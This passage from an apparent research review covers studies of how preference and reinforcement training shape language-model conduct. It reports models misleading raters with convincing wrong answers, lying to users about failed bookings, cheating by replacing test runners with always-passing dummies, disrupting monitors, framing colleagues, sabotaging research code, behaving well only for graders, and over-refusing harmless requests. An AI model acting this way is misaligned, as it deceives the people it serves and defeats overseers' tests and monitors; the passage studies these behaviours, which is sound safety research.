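GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so only the first two rows isolate the training method. Failures also became less serious. In the test models, raters called a third fewer replies clearly unsafe after safe-completion training than after refusal training. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, an AI grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

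Safety did get slightly worse for the test model in one category, malicious requests for help with illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. The formula allows this because, between the extremes, greater helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. A borderline reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 scores 0.63, while a completely safe one with h = 0.5 scores only 0.5.

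Some later work keeps refusals but makes them more constructive. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model should refuse, but steers the refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives.

### Errors that persuade

Evasion is easy to see, but a rater can score a wrong answer that sounds right as both helpful and true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing.

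The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general chat preferences. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

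People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They approved more of the outputs after the models were trained, although those outputs were correct hardly more often than before.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
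|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

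In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the reading experiment. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the story. In most cases, then, the model had no way to learn the right answer, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded right.

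Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to shortened stories and a reward model that wasn't given the full story, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

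*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original team, who defend the set-up as realistic. They argue that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. The second point fairly describes many human raters. But a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the passage, so the reading results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They do show what can happen when neither the model nor the grader has access to the truth. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

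Invented references are a more ordinary case of the same fault. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is without checking the references, a laborious step that preference training tends to skip.

### Training on users' ratings

Users are cheaper raters than contractors, but they have more reason to reward the wrong thing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their method learned from single rated replies instead of pairs, and they repeated the training over several rounds of new conversations.

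The study used four settings where a bad reply could please the user. In the therapy setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit. In the booking setting, the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. In the other two, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, or wanted agreement with their political views. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned to behave badly.

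In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background notes and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the data. But the safety data improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

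The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and remove any it judged harmful. This often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this more often than it missed the lies, and users would find it harder to spot than a missing ticket.

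The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings so that bad advice would be rewarded, so the results don't show how often real ratings would have this effect. OpenAI thinks user ratings probably contributed to the flattery in its withdrawn GPT-4o update, which suggests that the risk is real. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the lead researchers on this study, doubt Wen and colleagues' evidence about paid raters but accept that training on user feedback has led models to mislead people in practice.

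### Trades and progress in newer models

Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models show some trade-offs, but also cases where several goals improved together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares it with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones. It was markedly less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Both trade-offs are in the direction Alexander predicted, but they aren't equal exchanges, since Anthropic describes both improvements as large and the increase in discouraging replies as slight.

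Claude Opus 5 did better. Anthropic reports that it still replied harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate and refused harmless requests about as rarely as any recent model.

Developers can train a model to refuse less and still move the refusals to another part of the product, so a low refusal rate for the model itself doesn't guarantee that users get answers. Anthropic measured very low rates of needless refusal for Claude Fable 5 in its standard safety tests. But Fable 5 runs behind separate classifiers that block risky topics, and these also affected outside tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Another firm, Vals AI, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on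 biology and cybersecurity questions. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but chose to keep blocking some harmless uses as a safety margin.

Trade-offs seem to be milder in more capable models. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, reward models trained only on helpfulness data did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, so the two goals conflicted. But when the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Adding summary quality as another goal did not make large models perform worse, so the conflict was fairly specific to helpfulness and harmlessness.

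None of these studies directly tests the full circle, because none penalised unhelpful, false and offensive replies in turn and measured all three faults after each round. The booking assistant study comes closest, because filtering out one deception taught the assistant another. Anthropic's first assistants became evasive with more harmlessness training, and more willing to help with dangerous requests when trained only to be helpful. Constitutional AI and safe completions avoided this trade-off by rewarding a kind of reply that earlier training had hardly rewarded, like the tactful reply to the beginner's story. Both had side effects, but these were smaller than the faults they replaced.

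## When training on good conduct improves conduct in untrained areas

The developers of Constitutional AI and safe completions trained their models on harmful requests and mostly tested them on the same kind of request. A harder test is whether rewarding a model for good conduct in one area, such as medical advice, improves its conduct in another, such as programming. The strongest evidence that it can is a study OpenAI published in June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues.

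### Fifteen traits in 5% of the training data

The researchers chose 15 traits they expected to matter in many situations. Truthfulness, for example, means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports. Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown and not manipulating the people in charge. The other traits include fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and protecting the weaker party when power is unequal.

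A language model then wrote conversations, each based on one trait and one of 12 domains, such as law, education or engineering. Its instructions were to write hard cases in which neither ordinary helpfulness nor a refusal would be good enough. In one, a user is writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the model cited earlier. Each conversation has its own grading criteria, which in this case reward the model for plainly withdrawing the claim and offering only claims the user can check.

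These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix for reinforcement learning. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same computing power, but trained only on the standard mix. On new conversations about the same traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran both models on 53 evaluations not built around the training data, covering deception, reward hacking, health and other subjects. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

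The paper doesn't name those three, or the nine evaluations that failed to improve. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that use data from real users, so at least two of the nine are of that kind. These 16 are the most realistic tests in the set, but the average gain on them was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The benefit for ordinary users may therefore be smaller than the headline figure.

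### Training on health alone

In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the researchers measured conduct in other areas. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains were significant, and the model did significantly worse on one evaluation. The table shows four of the results, and higher scores mean better conduct.

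| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be chance. The first is large, though a score of 0.4 means that the model still often cheated.

The researchers also tried the reverse, training a model on trait conversations that left out health and science. The model still improved on ten evaluations of physical and mental health, including some that used doctors' grading criteria. Overlap in subject between the training and test questions therefore can't explain the gains.

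Jagadeesh and colleagues think that many kinds of good conduct depend on a few underlying traits. They looked for signs of this in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was weak, at 0.11, but higher than chance would produce. One common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. The scores therefore seem to reflect something shared, but most of the variation has other causes.

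They also acknowledge that the evaluations may be more similar to the training than they look. Admitting that a medical reference doesn't exist and admitting that a coding task is impossible are both forms of honesty. The health-only result is good evidence that honesty can carry over from one subject to another, but weaker evidence that training on one virtue produces a different one.

### Refusals, rewards and capability

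To check whether the new conversations alone explained the improvement, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model improved on seven, so what the training rewarded mattered.

The trait-trained model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chats. To see whether the extra refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points.

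However, seven of those 20 evaluations tested the trained traits themselves. The average gain was about 20 points on those seven and 6 points on the other 13. Almost no gain remained on tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning. More frequent refusal may explain much of the improvement there, although refusing can be the right response when a test prompts a model to scheme.

More surprisingly, the trait-trained model was more capable. It solved 30.5% of the problems in a demanding programming test, compared with the baseline's 23.4%, and did better on graduate-level science questions. This is reassuring for developers who worry that training for good conduct reduces performance. But it also means some gains, such as those in medical accuracy, might come from a better model overall. Chance differences between training runs could have contributed too, since the paper's error bars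 cover only variation between test samples.

### Resistance to harmful prompts and retraining

The researchers next prompted both models to give poor medical guidance. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful, safety-conscious guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

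They also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

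Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other areas in the trait-trained model. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the other model had undergone no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. This doubt doesn't apply to the results on the 53 evaluations or the harmful prompts, where the baseline had received equal training.

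The study also doesn't show that penalising a few bad outputs would have such wide effects. It graded every answer for a broad trait, using criteria that described what a good answer would contain. The training probably made low-scoring answers less likely too, but a detector that flags one form of cheating gives the model much less information about which alternative is better.

### How an unrewarded trait can spread

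Training can change a trait that the reward never measures if the trait tends to occur in highly rewarded outputs. A simple model of training makes this precise. Suppose that each step multiplies the probability p of every output y by exp(ηr), where r is the output's reward and η is the size of the step, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

new p(y) = p(y) × exp(η × r(y)) / Σ p(y′) × exp(η × r(y′))

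For a small step, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, so the new probability is about p × [1 + η(r − mean reward)]. Let s be the amount of some trait in each output. Multiplying by s and adding up over all outputs gives

change in mean s ≈ η × [mean of (r × s) − mean r × mean s] = η × Cov(r, s)

The covariance is positive if the trait is more common in highly rewarded outputs and negative if it is less common. This is a form of the Price equation, which the evolutionary biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

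Suppose a model can give four answers to a question. Training gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0, whether or not they open by complimenting the user.

| Answer | Reward | Before training | After one step, η = 1 | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with compliment | 1 | 0.30 | 0.483 | 0.75 |
| Correct, no compliment | 1 | 0.10 | 0.161 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, with compliment | 0 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 0 |
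| Wrong, no compliment | 0 | 0.40 | 0.237 | 0 |
| **All answers with a compliment** | | **0.50** | **0.602** | **0.75** |

Before training, the mean reward is 0.4, half the answers contain a compliment, and 30% are both correct and complimentary. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.10 in the share of answers with compliments. The actual rise is 0.102. This share stops rising once every answer is correct, because the rewards are then all equal and the covariance is zero.

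If developers subtract λ from the reward for each compliment, the covariance becomes 0.10 − 0.25λ, where 0.25 is the variance of the trait. A penalty of 0.4 would therefore be just enough to stop the initial spread of compliments. It would also make correct answers spread about a sixth more slowly, because many of them contain compliments. The same penalty shifts any other trait u by about −ηλ × Cov(s, u). If answers without compliments tend to be rude, penalising compliments makes the model ruder.

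This formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't by itself explain why training on health conversations would change the code a model writes. That can happen only if the model's answers to both kinds of prompt depend on the same parameters, as a penalised reply and its rewordings do.

### Trait hitchhiking in small models

In November 2026, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer tested a more general version of the equation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They call the spread or decline of an unrewarded trait "trait hitchhiking". They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

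Real training steps don't follow the exponential rule exactly, so Soubki and colleagues replace exp(ηr) with ω, each output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the text, its average changes by exactly Cov(ω, s).

They first checked this on a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. The trait was sycophancy, which they measured by how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers towards it.

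When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, sycophancy stayed near zero. A random guess is right 25% of the time, so copying was better than guessing only when the suggestions were right more often than that. The equation's final estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always copying.

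The researchers also tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it learned to solve school mathematics problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five training steps, although the model's accuracy kept rising after that. When training did not alter the layers that produced these features, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

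The match was less close when every layer could change. The same text could then activate a feature more or less than before, so the equation requires a second term. One feature became less active overall even though selection was making it more common. The estimates for the first few steps were also noisy, because 512 samples carried only as much information as 6 to 12 independent ones.

The equation holds by algebra, because ω is calculated by comparing the model before and after each step. Close agreement is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and these experiments mainly test whether the equation can be estimated from samples. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting rather than a forecast.

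Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, forecast the effects of changing how much a reward model valued features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. Before training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each altered reward model, they calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. These covariances correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting models. They also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. The researchers excluded two of the eight altered reward models, under a rule set in advance, because answer length ran out of control.

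Forecasts of the gap between the reward model's score and the score from stronger judges were less reliable. Over the first 30 steps they ranked the changes to the reward model almost perfectly, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed. The covariances change as the policy changes, so a forecast made from the starting model becomes outdated.

### Misconduct that spreads

Bad conduct can spread too. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models to imitate code with security flaws. The models then said that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

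Betley's models learned by imitation. Later that year, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reported the same effect after reinforcement learning. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in prompts or by training it on invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had actually used. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage the study's own code.

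Outsiders couldn't repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a version from open models and public programming problems. Golechha, Black and Bloom published the results in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The tasks allowed three cheats, including exiting the program with a success code before the tests ran.

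All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. When the models instead learned about the cheats from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. Misconduct beyond these cheats was much less consistent, as the table shows for some of the worst runs.

| Model and source of knowledge | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
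|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |

Most of the misconduct came from two tests, and two runs of the same model could differ by 26 points on one of them. Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misconduct even when the researchers disabled the cheats, so the increase from cheating is uncertain for that model. For Olmo 32B, the increase after training on documents was statistically significant.

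In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding tasks without the hints or the documents, and let the models discover the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. On some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

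The models also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but their conduct otherwise barely changed. On the six tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored about zero for misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke wider misconduct by adding a prompt during training that called cheating profoundly unsafe. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered. Although the models were now disobeying an explicit moral instruction, their conduct elsewhere didn't change.

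### Why the results differ

The choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov showed that Kimi and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned when they were trained to imitate bad examples. But Claude may connect cheating with bad character more strongly than open models do. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models also have a weaker sense of who they are, which would make them less likely to go from "I am doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". They propose testing this by training a model's character before reinforcement learning.

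The invented documents could matter because they present cheating as one recognisable kind of behaviour. Misconduct was strongest in Anthropic's experiments, inconsistent in the AI Security Institute's and nearly absent in the experiment without documents. In two of the institute's four models, the documents alone raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen. But both organisations also found some misconduct when they used prompts instead, so documents aren't necessary. A prompt that describes the cheats might have a similar effect.

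The two teams make opposite guesses about how the variety of cheats affects misconduct. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised three tricks, and that more varied cheats would force a model to learn something more general and so lead to more misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied cheats and found less misconduct. They suggest that their models learned a set of tricks without a common identity behind them. A toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that variety favours reward-seeking, which need not involve malice. The experiments also differed in their tasks, hints and training settings, so they can't show whether variety increases or reduces misconduct.

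Other differences may have hidden or prevented an effect. Yudelson and Ivanov trained almost entirely on programming and concede that their training may have been too weak. In a few of the institute's runs, a stronger KL term seemed to produce models that cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. These models misbehaved less outside the training tasks. The institute also replaced Anthropic's graders, which had counted some confused or garbled answers from small models as misconduct.

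The Price equation suggests another reason that imitation spreads misconduct more reliably than reinforcement learning. Imitation can raise the probability of text that the model would almost never have written, including text that strongly suggests a malicious author, whereas reinforcement learning only reweights what the model already produces. If the model's cheating solutions are no more malicious in tone or reasoning than its honest ones, malice doesn't covary with reward, so training doesn't select for it. OpenAI's trait training didn't depend on such a correlation because it rewarded honesty and the other traits directly.

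## Whether the unwanted behaviour is gone or only absent in some settings

OpenAI's trait-trained model beat its baseline on most of the evaluations, but a good score can have several causes. Training may have removed the tendency to misbehave, or it may have confined that tendency to prompts that resemble part of the training data. The model may also behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, in which case it could behave differently when it expects no grader or one that is easy to fool.

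### Telling the outcomes apart

Suppose developers penalise a coding assistant for editing tests, and it no longer does so in any check they run. They can test whether the habit survives in some contexts by adding details from the original training, such as its templates or file names, to new prompts. To check whether the model is behaving well only to satisfy the grader, they can keep the prompt the same and change what the model believes the grader wants.

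| What training did | Standard test | Prompt resembles the original training | Model believes the grader rewards cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the tendency | No cheating | No cheating | No cheating |
| Confined it to a context | No cheating | Cheating | No cheating |
| Taught the model to please the grader | No cheating | Depends on what the prompt suggests about the grader | Cheating |

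A prompt that resembles the old training may also lead the model to believe its old grader is scoring it, so testing with such a prompt can't by itself separate the last two rows. Keeping the prompt fixed and changing what the model believes about grading can separate them, because a habit triggered by a template should appear regardless of that belief. Real models may also fall between the rows, for example by producing what graders reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

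### Misconduct that needs a cue

Training a model on insecure code can cause broad misconduct, known as emergent misalignment, which researchers can then try to remove. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an added system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This prompt made the questions look more like the coding data.

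After 10,000 examples of good chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, while a GPT-4o that had never trained on the insecure code gave none. The good chat had reduced misaligned answers in both settings. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from three separately trained models, so 0.41% is only about ten answers.

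The effect was far larger when one training set mixed the insecure code with the good chat. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions but to 22.3% of those with the coding prompt. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% without the coding prompt and 31.2% with it. Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt only to 25.0%, and its rate on the plain questions stayed near zero. Diluting the insecure code therefore did little to reduce misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

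One likely reason is that a model can fit a mixed training set perfectly by behaving badly around code and well in chat. When the examples of good chat come afterwards, nothing in the data keeps reinforcing that difference, which may be why less misconduct remained.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, was the same as before training.

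Developers can also try to prevent emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting, which means adding a prompt during training that requests or excuses the bad behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as obedience to an instruction. One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code, each with a system prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. This suppressed misconduct in tests without a system prompt, but misconduct returned under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." These harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1.

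All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about training with rewards. In one that came closer, GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, which it had written under an inoculation prompt. When the test included that exact prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. In a related experiment, using a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

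Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more direct case from Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking. A model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning still misbehaved in some contexts after RLHF.

### Why suppressed behaviour comes back

Further training can also test whether a fault is gone. If the fault returns easily, that is evidence about what the earlier training did. It is also a practical problem, because companies often fine-tune open models.

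He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, start from an earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The chance of a harmful reply is roughly

P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation | harmful opening)

Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of opening a reply harmfully and a 0.9 chance of continuing harmfully after such an opening, so 45% of its replies are harmful. If training cuts the chance of a harmful opening to 0.001 but leaves the chance of a harmful continuation unchanged, the rate falls to 0.09% and the model looks safe. If later fine-tuning on something else raises the chance of a harmful opening to 0.1, the rate rises to 9%. If the original training had also cut the chance of a harmful continuation to 0.05, the rate after the later fine-tuning would be 0.5%.

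Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't easily reach the continuation, because once harmful openings are rare, the sampled answers hardly ever include one to recover from.

The researchers' method, PEARL, supplies those openings. They first collect bad answers from the misbehaving model. During training, PEARL cuts one of these answers at a random point and places the fragment after the question, as if the model had already written it. The model then writes several continuations, and training rewards those that return to good behaviour. Only the new text affects the update. PEARL compares each continuation only with others from the same fragment, so the easy cases, where the model starts from the bare question, don't dominate training. Otherwise the method works like GRPO.

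He and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to misbehave. One version of GPT-OSS-20B followed planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given (E) as the answer. The table shows how often a hint changed a right answer to the planted wrong one after training meant to suppress this, and then after two kinds of further fine-tuning.

| Suppression method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of following hints |
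|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The last column is weaker evidence of a dormant habit than it looks, because some of the returning cheating could be newly learned. The researchers originally created the cheating model by training it on 2,000 examples, which raised the cheating rate to 70.3%. The suppressed models picked up less cheating from the same number of examples, though the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways.

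The middle column is stronger evidence, because the rate roughly doubled even though the reasoning examples had nothing to do with planted hints. But the original GPT-OSS-20B followed the hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat, so some of the rise may be a return towards its original tendency to follow them.

PEARL's advantage was clearer for a broader fault. Another version of GPT-OSS-20B, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. Training it to imitate good answers reduced this to 3.8%, GRPO to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. When each resulting model was trained on up to 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% after imitation and 6.3% after GRPO, but stayed below 2% after PEARL. PEARL samples more answers per question than ordinary GRPO, but it still did better when GRPO sampled the same number.

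In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, imitation held up better than PEARL after 2,000 new examples of following hints. The researchers think this is because the fault was narrow, so they could write corrective examples for the exact cue. GRPO on its own failed to suppress the fault in this model, which still followed hints 74.8% of the time, because too few of the model's sampled answers were good enough to provide a contrast. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples then brought the rate down to 5.2%, which shows that further training can largely remove a fault as well as revive it.

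PEARL also needs examples of bad answers to cut into fragments. It can make the suppression of a known fault more durable, but it can't be used on a fault that developers haven't found.

### Behaving well for the grader

A model that behaves well to please a grader is harder to detect, because it may behave well in every setting its developers test. Researchers call this reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from reward hacking. A boat-racing program that earned points in an unintended way was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A language model that could rig its tests, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its reason to refrain no longer applies when nobody is checking.

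If penalising rigged tests only changes a model's belief about what graders penalise in that kind of task, the model may go on rigging tests where it expects a different grader or none. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary support from a 2025 study in which alignment training generalised much less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

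Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of the unwanted behaviour. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without the reasoning. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the file's metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model chose what the grader rewarded. The researchers picked such transcripts as striking examples, not typical ones.

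### Teaching o3 opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore measured how much a model's actions change when its beliefs about the grader change. They used several checkpoints from one o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership cares about finishing the task.
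2. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on each set. The documents resembled ordinary pretraining text, so each copy took in the claims as background knowledge.
3. Both copies then did the same tasks.
4. The researchers compared how often each copy did what one side wanted. A large gap in the grader's favour means that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.
5. They repeated this with checkpoints from earlier and later in the run.

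Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may discount the statement or treat it as a test. In one transcript, the newer model GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

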